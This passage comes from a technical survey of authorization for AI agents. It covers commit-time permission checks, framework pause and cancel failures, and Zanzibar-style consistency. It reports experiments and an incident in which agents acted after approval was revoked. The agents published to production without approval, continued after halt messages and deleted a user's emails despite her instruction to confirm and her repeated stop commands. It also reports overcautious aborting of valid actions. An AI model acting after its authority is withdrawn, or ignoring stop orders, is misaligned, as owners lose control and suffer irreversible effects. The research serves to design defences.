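For revocation to take effect immediately, the system would need a way to cancel reservations or a commit coordinated between the two services. The ticket service also does not recheck dependencies or the path, so an agent can still use a reservation it holds just after someone has cancelled its branch.

Shortening a reservation's lifetime reduces this lag, but some reservations then expire before use. Santos-Grueiro measured how often this happened with sixteen workers changing different resources. When each worker had its own client process, about 96% of the changes finished in time with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and over 99% did with 300 milliseconds. When all sixteen workers shared one client process, the median wait between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds. A model that reasoned for several seconds while holding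 a reservation would need the reservation to last that long, so it is better to issue it after the model has written its request.

A longer lifetime does not help workers that compete for the same resource. When sixteen workers held reservations for the same version, the first write advanced the version and the other fifteen failed.

The delay is small compared with a model's reasoning time. The median time from the first check to the completed change was 47 to 57 milliseconds on a desktop computer and on cloud machines. CommitGate's first check added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds compared with a simpler authoriser. This figure excludes the time taken by the reservations, which both systems used.

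### Completed tasks without permission

Ordinary agent tests can miss these failures. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its retail tasks, an address change, a return and a cancellation, and added an account permission that the owner could revoke. Five models ran each task: Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

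When the owner revoked the permission just before the first change to the database, the agents made an unauthorised change in 13 of 15 runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 full marks because the database ended up in the expected state. No unauthorised changes went through when the permission was checked in the same step as the change. In a separate condition, the agents could learn of the revocation from a status tool, and every model that received the notice made no change to the account.

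### Telling the model about the change

In a larger study, Santos-Grueiro gave the same five models 18 tasks on local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the attached conditions still held. Partway through each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The study compared agents that received no signal, agents that received a factual notice with the result of their preparation step, and agents that had a tool for looking up the current status.

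Each model had 36 runs of each kind without enforcement. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorised change, and the last column shows the number in which it used the status tool after the owner's change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Used the status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
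| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse blocked many of its runs. This happened more often on some tasks than on others, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

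A notice prevented nearly every unauthorised change by GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Qwen less, largely because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen had requested the preparation and the write together, so the write went out before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT, which nearly always used it, but made little difference to most of the others. Even with no signal, the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. GPT still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 cases, and Gemma in 13.

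*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) found much weaker responses, mostly with older models. The agents were running a read-only health check on a server when a message told them to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the message when it came at the end of a command's output. In the 20 runs where it came in the conversation, they always mentioned it but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested only with the message in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

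The models' ages and instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Santos-Grueiro's agents had been told to act only with a current approval, while Munirathinam's had simply been given a task. Finishing a harmless health check is also less serious than making an unauthorised change. In a further test by Munirathinam with simulated tools, Gemini stopped every time, but five other models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs. Overall, 28 of 120 runs stopped, compared with all 120 when the software around the model ended the run as soon as the halt message appeared. Such software controls only the loop it runs in, so it can't withdraw a request that another service has already received.

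Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave each model the result of a validity check and asked it to commit or abort, with no chance to investigate further. GPT committed 4 of 215 actions flagged as invalid, but aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions and 22 of 54 valid ones. Qwen, however, committed 207 of 215 invalid actions.

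In some systems, the model gets no turn to respond to a notice. LangChain's approval feature shows the current state when the model requests a write, waits for a person to approve it and then runs the write without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed a relevant fact during that wait in 23 runs, and all 28 waiting writes went ahead. A model's own write can also make an approval out of date. Each of five models requested two writes to the same ticket, and the approver accepted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, but LangChain still applied the second write for all five models. With a check at the ticket service, none of these unauthorised writes went through.

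### What agents do after a refusal

Santos-Grueiro also ran the five models in OpenHands on two coding tasks. Each agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests, then test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner revoked the production approval without notice after the agent had read it. The agent had a separate approval for staging, a trial environment, and instructions to publish there if it lost the production approval.

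GPT, Fable and Sonnet made twelve such runs between them with a release service that checked only whether the code repository had changed. In all twelve, the agents published to production without approval, and the published code always passed its tests. In twelve further runs, the service also checked the grant, and nothing reached production. The agents published to staging in eleven of these runs and stopped in the other. None of them had looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. When the approval was intact, the agents published to production normally in all twelve runs. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the tasks even with an intact approval, so their runs are weak evidence of how they handle a refusal.

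The service study had 42 cases per model in which an agent could still finish its task after a refusal, for example by renewing an approval's conditions or completing a missing step. GPT finished in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable finished in all 29 cases that Anthropic's safeguards didn't block. In another 66 cases, the owner had withdrawn the authority without replacing it, and the right response was to stop.

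The enforcing service let no unauthorised change through in any of these experiments, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The experiments do measure how much legitimate work still gets through. In the service study, enforcement refused no writes in runs without a change.

A notice that an approval has been withdrawn or changed can spare an agent wasted work and lead it to an alternative that the owner allows. However, the owner may revoke an approval after the model last checked it, and only the enforcing service can catch that. It has to do so before the commit because some effects are irreversible. Zhou and Zhang give the example of information disclosed to an outsider.

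### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of CTA in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The main theorem shows that every commit in a sequence has one complete and valid candidate when it takes effect, even if the environment revokes grants, changes versions or cancels branches between steps. A second theorem shows that a reservation works once, for one exact effect, and no later than τ + 2ε after issue.

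The main theorem assumes complete mediation and an atomic check. Counterexamples show that both assumptions are necessary. If a write bypasses the service, or the service applies an earlier decision after a revocation, an unauthorised change can go through.

The proof that rules out the pooled ticket change also assumes that the policy requires a premise, that the systems issuing claims are honest, and that no two candidates share an identifier. If an issuer reuses an identifier, a pooled set of claims can look like one candidate. Santos-Grueiro's two cross-service prototypes do not meet the theorem's honest-issuer condition, so that part of the proof does not cover them. The proofs also leave out crash recovery and do not show that the Python code matches the model.

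The check also depends on accurate information. When the component that looks up the current state wrongly reported that the evidence was current, all three test services allowed requests that had no authority.

Even with accurate facts, a check can enforce only the conditions written into it. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested this limit with BSC-R, a similar commit-time check. On 10,302 actions with simulated changes after approval, BSC-R stopped all 4,403 that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. A version that checked only the requested action let through 61% of the invalid actions, and one that checked only the state of the authority let through 39%.

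Shu then ran BSC-R on 2,560 attacks from a test suite published with another system, CONTINUITY. This time, BSC-R let through 25% of the invalid effects. Most failures involved facts that BSC-R did not record, such as where data had come from. CONTINUITY let none through, but the suite tests the conditions that CONTINUITY was built to enforce. Shu's reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's method let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and enforcing service, so the figure doesn't measure CommitGate's own performance.

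Whether an atomic check catches a change depends on which facts the policy covers. In Santos-Grueiro's analysis of the seventeen advisories, fourteen of the fixes check something that every CTA policy must cover, such as whether the approval is current or which machine it names. The other three check facts that a policy's author has to think of and list: the contents of a script, the program a command name resolves to, and the folder a link points to. An atomic check that omitted the script's contents would still have let the rewritten script run.

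## Pausing, rejecting and cancelling when agents work in parallel

Many developers rely on the agent framework, the library that runs the model's tool calls, for approval checks instead of building them into the enforcing service. These frameworks usually have controls for requesting a person's approval, resuming after the answer, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. In all six, some actions still took effect after the operator had reason to believe the run had stopped.

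### What an operator expects

Khan reduces the expectations to four conditions and gives each a test with a yes-or-no result:

| Control | What the operator expects | The framework fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Nothing that the approval should hold back happens between the pause and the decision | an effect on a parallel branch lands while the run is paused |
| Rejection | A rejected effect never happens | the effect has already landed when the person says no |
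| Resumption | Each effect happens at most once | an effect that came before the approval request happens again afterwards |
| Cancellation or timeout | No effect lands once the caller has learned of the stop | a tool that was already running produces its effect later |

The tests ran small fixed workflows without a language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each tool wrote to a log when its effect committed.

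Khan infers these conditions from the controls' names and documentation, and no framework formally promises them. For example, a reader could take the phrase "pause graph execution at specific points" in LangGraph's documentation to mean that the whole run pauses. The condition on approval is the most debatable. A developer may want to pause only one branch so that unrelated branches keep working while a person decides. But an operator who sees a paused run may reasonably assume that it has stopped sending emails and moving money.

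### How a parallel action escapes the pause

Suppose an agent has to deploy a new build and email customers about it. The developer requires approval for the deployment but not the email, expecting that no email will go out while the run is paused. The model plans both actions at once.

1. The framework starts the deployment branch and the email branch in the same step.
2. The deployment branch reaches its approval request and pauses.
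3. The email branch has no approval request of its own, so it sends the email.
4. The framework reports that the run is paused and shows the owner the request.
5. The owner rejects the deployment. The old build stays in place, but customers already have an email announcing the new one.

In the earlier example of the withdrawn release, the agent checked too early. Here the action goes ahead before the owner has answered. Answering faster wouldn't help, because in every framework that leaked, the parallel effect finished before control returned to a program that could deliver a decision. Khan tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the effect occurred during the pause in all 20 runs at each length.

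LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds called supersteps. It starts every branch that is ready and waits for the round to finish before it begins another. To find out exactly which effects escape, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows of three to eight steps, each with one approval request and one to three effects:

| Position of the effect | Landed during the pause |
| --- | --- |
| On a parallel branch, in the same superstep as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
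| On a parallel branch, in a later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

A developer who defines the workflow by hand can therefore prevent the leak in LangGraph by moving effects to a later superstep. The developer can't do this when the model decides at run time which tools to call together.

### Results for six frameworks

The table shows whether each failure occurred in the releases Khan tested.

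| Framework | Parallel effect during the pause | Double execution on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes, for tools in a separate thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | yes | no | yes, for tools in a separate thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | yes | no | yes, for tools in a separate thread | yes |
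| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes, for tools in a separate thread | no |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | no approval before the action | not tested | yes, for tools in a separate thread | yes, and the caller has to wait for it |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In all five frameworks that could ask for approval before an action, the parallel effect went ahead and the person's rejection came too late to stop it. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. Because those designs schedule work differently, a bug in one scheduler is an unlikely explanation. CrewAI's human-input feature asked for feedback only after the tool had run, so it had no approval pause for a parallel effect to bypass.

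Double execution happens because LangGraph saves the workflow's state at a pause but reruns the paused step from the beginning when the answer arrives. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks whether to ship the goods, LangGraph charges the card again after a "yes". LangGraph's documentation warns about this. The simplest precaution is to put the charge in an earlier step. In the random workflows, each effect in a completed step happened exactly once. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK avoid the problem by saving the results of finished work.

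Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on the tool's programming language and on how the tool was written, which an operator is unlikely to know. Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool whenever the tool is waiting for something, but it can't interrupt a blocking tool in a separate thread. The caller then receives a cancellation notice while the thread keeps running and sends its request. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools continued after cancellation, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, its standard object for unfinished work.

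Agent products can have the same fault. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes three trials on Joshi's own desktop agent. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, and the agent immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but each time the command kept running and finished its work. The model then continues from a false record and might repeat an action that has already succeeded. In a related fault that Joshi lists, the approval request stays on the screen after the run has stopped, and a late click on "Allow" carries out the action.

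The frameworks differ most on time limits. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from the surrounding program, and the tools' actions still took effect after it expired. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. OpenAI's SDK rejected time limits on blocking tools because it could not enforce them, which is less convenient for developers but doesn't give them false assurance.

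### The same tests on Temporal

Developers who want reliable long-running workflows often choose a durable execution engine, which records each completed action so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the four tests on Temporal, a widely used engine. Temporal passed the resumption test. When Khan shut down the worker and forced a replay of the whole history, Temporal returned the recorded result instead of repeating the action, so the effect happened only once.

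The other failures also occurred in Temporal. While the workflow waited for a person's decision, a parallel action went ahead. Khan doesn't consider this a broken guarantee, because nothing in Temporal's documentation suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others. A blocking action took effect after cancellation unless it sent heartbeats, regular signals to the engine that let the action find out it has been cancelled. Another action took effect after its time limit. Moving to Temporal would therefore fix double execution but still let parallel actions go ahead while a person is deciding.

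### How often the leak would occur

The leak can happen only when a model requests an action and something else in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, each offering one consequential tool, such as one that issues refunds, and two harmless lookup tools. He ran each task 100 times per model. GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it made that call. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

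These averages combine very different rates across tasks. GPT-4o produced the pattern in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, while Claude produced it in 34 runs of the transfer task and never in the clean-up. Rates also varied with the service hosting the model. Llama's rate was close to zero when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and 8% through a different provider.

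Khan then connected live models to LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to trigger the leak, with 300 runs per model. The leak occurred in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with an earlier DeepSeek model, for a total of 215 in 1,200 runs. It occurred in every run that had the triggering pattern.

The 215 leaks show how readily models produce the pattern, but in many real systems it would do less harm than they suggest. Khan's test workflow always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, whereas the models' own plans combined one consequential call with lookups. If the developer had attached the approval to the consequential tool itself, as OpenAI's SDK allows, only the lookups would have run during the pause.

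The more dangerous plan has two consequential actions, one of them without its own approval request. GPT-4o produced this plan in all 500 runs of five tasks that called for two actions, such as deploying a build and notifying people, by requesting both in one turn. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes.

Yet in ordinary τ-bench episodes, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. The model requested a change in 71 of them, never alongside a lookup. GPT-4o requested several changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with change requests, and Claude never did. The leak is probably rare in everyday customer service and much more likely in jobs that naturally end with two separate actions.

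User reports give limited support to these findings. Khan found thirteen reports of these kinds of failure from outside developers in the frameworks' public issue trackers. Six concern double execution, five concern mishandled parallel approval requests and two concern work that continued after cancellation. None describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding. This kind of leak may be uncommon in practice, or operators may not notice it, since a person who has just clicked "reject" has little reason to check whether another action took effect. The thirteen reports aren't enough to tell which, because most come from LangGraph's large public tracker and nobody knows how many runs they are drawn from.

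### Newer models and releases

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is older than the Sonnet 5.5 that Santos-Grueiro tested. How often a model combines calls can change with each release, so Khan's percentages are weak evidence about current models. The frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model ran 100 retail cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action in the 300 rejection runs, and the models completed the approved work in 293 of the 300 approval runs. The paper did not repeat Khan's test with an unguarded action on a parallel branch, so the leak rate for these models is unknown.

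Tests also revealed new faults in how frameworks handle decisions, including some that kept approved actions from being carried out. When a person approved two parallel cancellations in one combined reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models, but separate replies worked. In CrewAI 1.15.37, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened, because the framework recorded the approval but did not put the waiting step back in its queue after a parallel pause. With the missing bookkeeping restored, all 672 actions happened. An owner who approves the cancellation of two orders and sees both approvals on record could easily miss that one order will still ship.

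Agno, another agent framework, failed to stop a bank transfer when a person approved it and then withdrew the approval in the same message that told the agent to continue. In all four cases with each model, Agno executed the transfer before it processed the new text. Deng and colleagues also replayed 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, and four of them performed the protected action after a rejection. Three did not check the person's response at all. The fourth took the correct branch for a rejection, but its author had mistakenly set that branch to write the status "Approved".

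When Khan wrote, LangGraph's maintainers had already fixed three bugs in the routing of parallel approvals, in January 2026, and accepted a partial fix for steps with a single approval request. Their own request for a general solution was still open in July.

The best evidence on later releases is a comparison of seven frameworks and protocols in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), including LangGraph 1.2.16, CrewAI 1.15.28 and version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's SDK. None of the seven has a built-in fence at the point where the action takes effect. Cancelling a LangGraph run stops its worker process, but a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's SDK still doesn't stop tools that block. Zhan and colleagues worked from documentation and released code, so they establish which controls exist but not whether the parallel-branch leak still occurs.

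### Run in sequence, leak or check every effect

Khan argues that any framework must choose between three outcomes if its branches both run at the same time and take effect independently, and an approval request pauses only its own branch.

If the email branch is ready to send while the deployment's approval is still undecided, the email will go out before the decision unless something delays it. The framework's own schedule can delay it, but then actions with effects wait for one another and run in sequence. The only other option is a separate component that receives every request to act, tracks which approvals are pending and releases the email only after a decision.

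Running in sequence adds limited delay, since only actions with effects have to wait and lookups can still run in parallel. τ-bench's own agent goes further and discards every tool call after the first in each turn. Running in sequence may be the simplest solution for an agent that makes a few changes per task, but it doesn't help with double execution or with a tool that keeps running after cancellation.

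The separate component could be part of the framework. Khan puts it outside, in a program called SoundGate, because a company may run several frameworks and would otherwise depend on each one to fix the problem and keep it fixed. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the action to SoundGate and performs it only if SoundGate releases it. Every submission names the run and an idempotency key, such as "refund" followed by the order number. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

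```
run already cancelled            → refuse
this run and key already released → refuse as a duplicate
this run and key already rejected → refuse
approval needed                  → hold until a person decides
otherwise                        → release
```

Each rule addresses one of the failures. The hold stops the parallel email from being sent during the pause, provided the developer has marked emails as needing approval. A rejected action stays rejected if the agent submits it again. When LangGraph repeats a step, the duplicate rule prevents a second charge. When a cancelled thread submits its request, the first rule blocks it, though the thread may keep computing. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, none of them leaked. SoundGate also prevented every failure in the table that Khan tried to repair, in all six frameworks.

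The order of the rules matters because a request can match several at once. If one person approves an action just after someone else has cancelled the run, SoundGate refuses the action because cancellation takes priority over approval.

### What the gate costs and depends on

In 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. To keep its decisions after a crash, it has to write them to disk before it responds, which takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are far shorter than the wait for a person to decide. When writing decisions to disk, SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients.

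When SoundGate is unavailable, the wrappers block all guarded actions. An approver who never answers similarly blocks a single action. Khan's remedy is a small program that rejects any request left waiting beyond a set time, so the agent gets a definite answer.

Khan checked the decision rules with formal methods, including a search of about 75 million possible states of a model of SoundGate. The work exposed two bugs that ordinary testing had missed, one of which let SoundGate release the same action twice. The proofs cover the model of the rules. Khan also compared the running program with that model over 12 million random operations and found no difference.

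SoundGate depends on every action passing through it, so a developer who forgets to wrap one tool leaves a way around it. Khan's stronger version uses Linux network controls that let the agent's tools connect only to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then gets a network error the first time it tries to act, instead of bypassing SoundGate unnoticed. Effects that travel through shared files or local connections between programs need further restrictions, which Khan tested separately.

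A gap remains between the release and the effect, so a payment still goes through if the owner cancels in between. SoundGate has already recorded the action as released by then, so if the wrapper crashes in that gap, SoundGate will refuse a second attempt and the payment may never happen. Lost replies create a similar uncertainty. To close the gap, the payment service must support a conditional write or a reservation like those in Santos-Grueiro's system.

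SoundGate also doesn't check whether the facts behind an approval still hold. A refund approved on Monday would go out on Tuesday even if a colleague had already settled the complaint another way.

### An agent that its owner could not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without doing so. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

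Two separate controls failed, and the first was her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue thought her main inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in the model's context. The agent lost the instruction during compaction. It had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but a test that never fills the context can't reveal this fault.

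The second was the means of stopping the agent. Yue repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini where the agent was running. Keeping the original instruction in the context might have prevented the deletions, but it would not have let her stop them from her phone once they had begun.

Both failures differ from the parallel-branch leak in Khan's tests, where the framework received the operator's decision and an effect landed regardless. Yue's instruction to wait existed only as text in the model's context, and her later commands had no effect on the running program. Better-worded messages would not reliably fix the second problem. Munirathinam's halt messages failed to stop two OpenAI models in the middle of a task, though models responded better to messages they received before starting. When a server's login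 notice told automated agents to stay out, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 100% of the runs in which they received it, depending on the model.

To keep instructions from being lost, Joshi recommends that the software reload standing rules from their original source after every summary and keep the person's own messages word for word as far as space allows. This makes the model more likely to follow the rule but doesn't enforce it. If every deletion had needed a release from a gate like SoundGate, the gate would have held the deletion of the emails whether or not the model followed the rule. Yue could also have cancelled the run from her phone, as long as the phone could reach the gate without going through the agent.

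## Google's Zanzibar and permission checks against old data

SoundGate keeps its decisions in one place, so each check uses the latest record. A service with users around the world can't easily work this way, because every check would have to travel to a central database. Such a service checks permissions against nearby copies instead, and a copy may not yet include a change made a few seconds ago.

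The standard treatment of this problem comes from Zanzibar, the system Google uses to decide who may open a file in Drive, a photo album or a calendar. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system's design, which several open-source systems have since adopted.

### Permissions as relationships

Zanzibar stores permissions as relation tuples. Each tuple gives a user or a group one relation to one object:

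```
doc:plan#viewer@17                    user 17 may view the plan
doc:plan#viewer@group:sales#member    members of the sales group may view it
group:sales#member@23                 user 23 belongs to the sales group
```

To check whether user 23 may view the plan, Zanzibar follows the second tuple to the sales group and finds user 23 there. A rule can also make documents inherit the access list of their folder. Removing a person from one group or one folder's access list can therefore end their access to thousands of documents without changing the documents.

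In 2019, Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples, with full copies in over 30 locations. It handled more than 10 million requests per second, of which only about 25,000 changed a permission, even at peak. The copies keep reads fast, but changes take time to reach them because each change commits among five replicas in the eastern and central United States before spreading to the rest of the world. The signals that synchronize the copies come eight seconds apart, so Pang and colleagues rely on a local copy only for data more than about ten seconds old.

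### The "new enemy" problem

A lagging copy does the most harm when someone who has lost access can see material added afterwards. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem, and it takes two forms:

| Step | Ignoring the order of two permission changes | Applying an old access list to new content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list | Alice removes Bob from a document's access list |
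| 2 | She asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list | She asks Charlie to add new text to the document |
| 3 | A server applies the move but not yet the removal, so Bob can open the new documents | A server has the new text but checks a list from before the removal, so Bob can read it |

Alice did things in the right order both times, but her request to Charlie never passed through the permission system. It might have been a remark in a corridor or, if Charlie is an AI agent, a prompt. Lamport clocks, a classic method for ordering events across computers, don't solve this because they need everyone involved to take part, including the people.

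### Timestamps and consistency tokens

Zanzibar keeps its tuples in Spanner, Google's global database, which gives every change a timestamp. Spanner's clocks have a known maximum error, and the database waits out that error before it confirms a change. By the time Alice learns that she has removed Bob, anything she then asks Charlie to do will get a later timestamp. This gives two guarantees:

```
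if change x led to change y:    T(x) < T(y)
snapshot at time T:             every change with a timestamp up to T, and no others
```

Using a single snapshot for each check solves the first form of the problem. In a snapshot from before Charlie's move, the new documents don't yet inherit the folder's list. Any snapshot that includes the move also includes Bob's removal, which has an earlier timestamp.

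The second form needs something more, because the text of the document isn't in Zanzibar. A snapshot from before Bob's removal is consistent in itself but too old for the new text. Always using the latest snapshot would fix this, but it would require slow trips between regions and make checks fail more often. Zanzibar instead issues a consistency token called a zookie, which encodes a timestamp:

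1. When Charlie is about to save the new text, Drive asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks this against the latest data.
2. If he may, the reply includes a zookie with the time of that check, which is later than Bob's removal.
3. Drive stores the zookie and the new text together in one atomic write.
4. When anyone opens the document, Drive sends the zookie with the permission check, and Zanzibar must use data at least that recent.

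Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list at 10:00:00, Charlie saves new content at 10:00:02, and Bob tries to open the document at 10:00:04 through a data centre whose copy of the list is complete only up to 9:59:58. That copy still includes Bob, so a check against it would let him in. The zookie stored with Charlie's save requires the check to use data at least as recent as the save, so the server fetches newer data and refuses him.

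A zookie sets the oldest snapshot Zanzibar can use for a check, and any later one is also acceptable. Most documents haven't changed in the last ten seconds, so a nearby copy is new enough for them. Requests with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as requests with newer ones.

Zanzibar's slowest permission checks took longer when their zookies, the tokens that set how fresh the data must be, were recent. In one week in December 2018, the median check took about 3 milliseconds with either a recent or an older zookie. The slowest 5% took at least 60 milliseconds with a recent zookie and at least 9.5 with an older one. The median permission change took 127 milliseconds.

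Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, with less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. In that figure, a check with an older zookie counts as successful if it finishes within 5 seconds. A check with a recent zookie is allowed 15 seconds, because Spanner may need up to 10 seconds to choose a new lead replica after a failure.

If an application sends no zookie, Zanzibar uses the most recent data it can without slowing the reply. An application that fails to store or send its zookies therefore still gets quick answers, but it loses the protection against the second form of the problem.

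### Two agents with one access list

A zookie ties a permission check to the age of the content, so the check may miss the latest revocation. Suppose two agents at a construction company work from the same access list. One removes Bob, a contractor who has left the project, while the other is sending him a plan.

| Time | Step | May Bob view the plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | A colleague saves the plan, with a zookie for that moment | yes |
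| 10:00:20 | The access agent removes Bob | no |
| 10:00:22 | The mail agent checks Bob's access with the plan's zookie. Zanzibar uses a snapshot from 10:00:15 and returns "yes" | no |
| 10:00:30 | The mail agent sends Bob the plan as an attachment | no |

Zanzibar worked as designed, because the snapshot was newer than the plan. AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) defends this choice. AuthZed, which makes the open-source system SpiceDB, modelled on Zanzibar, argues that showing Bob an unchanged document does no harm, since he could have read it a few seconds earlier. This argument is weaker if he never opened the document while he had access. It also covers only viewing, whereas the attachment gives him a copy to keep. AuthZed makes an exception for other actions. For example, someone who lost the right to delete a document a few seconds ago should not be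 able to delete it now.

A check against the latest data would have stopped this email. So would a check with the zookie that Zanzibar returned when the access agent removed Bob, but the mail agent could have used that zookie only if the access agent had passed it on.

Neither would help if the mail agent had checked at 10:00:18, when Bob still had access, and then spent twelve seconds writing its message. Only a check that is atomic with sending the message, like those Santos-Grueiro proposes, could catch the removal. The company could also have the agent send a link instead of an attachment. The document service would then check Bob's access when he opened the link and refuse him.

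Editing leaves a similar gap. Pang and colleagues want Charlie's right to edit checked when he is about to save, but they don't require the check and the edit to be in the same transaction, so he could lose that right between the two. If an agent obtained its zookie and then spent a minute writing, it would store a token that was a minute too old, and a later check with that token could miss the removal of anyone's access during that minute.

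Zanzibar offers an atomic check for changes to the access list. An object can have a lock tuple, which works like the version number in a compare-and-swap. Without it, the mail agent could rewrite the list from an old copy and put Bob back on it. The check works only if both agents update the lock tuple, and it doesn't protect the email.

### Freshness settings in SpiceDB and OpenFGA

SpiceDB lets a developer choose how fresh the data must be for each request. Its equivalent of a zookie is ZedToken. AuthZed's *Consistency* lists four settings:

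| Setting | Data used for the check |
| --- | --- |
| `minimize_latency` | A recent snapshot that is probably in the cache |
| `at_least_as_fresh` | Data no older than the supplied ZedToken |
| `at_exact_snapshot` | Data from exactly the moment in the ZedToken |
| `fully_consistent` | The latest data when the request begins, without the cache |

Permission checks use `minimize_latency` unless the developer chooses otherwise. According to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*, such a check can miss changes from about the last five seconds by default, and some configurations lengthen that window. AuthZed warns that using only this setting leaves time for the new enemy problem to occur. It recommends ZedTokens for most production systems and `fully_consistent` only for the few requests that need it, because bypassing the cache slows the reply and adds load to the database.

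Even a `fully_consistent` check can return an outdated answer, because SpiceDB selects the snapshot at the start of the request and ignores later writes. If Bob's removal committed while the check was still running, the check would return "yes".

AuthZed goes further than Zanzibar's protocol by advising developers to update a document's stored ZedToken when someone gains or loses access, as well as when the content changes. If the access agent had done this when it removed Bob, the mail agent's check at 10:00:22 would have included the removal. If Bob had access through a group or folder, however, revoking that access would not change the plan itself, so the application would also have to take account of a token stored with that group or folder.

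OpenFGA, another open-source system based on Zanzibar, has two consistency modes for queries. `MINIMIZE_LATENCY`, the default, uses the cache when possible, and `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` bypasses the cache and reads from the database. The cache is off unless an operator turns it on, and without it both modes give strongly consistent answers. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* says a feature like zookies is only under consideration.

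In the meantime, OpenFGA suggests storing the time of each document's last change and using the slower setting only for recently changed documents. Its sample code, in the version of 7 September 2026, does the opposite:

```
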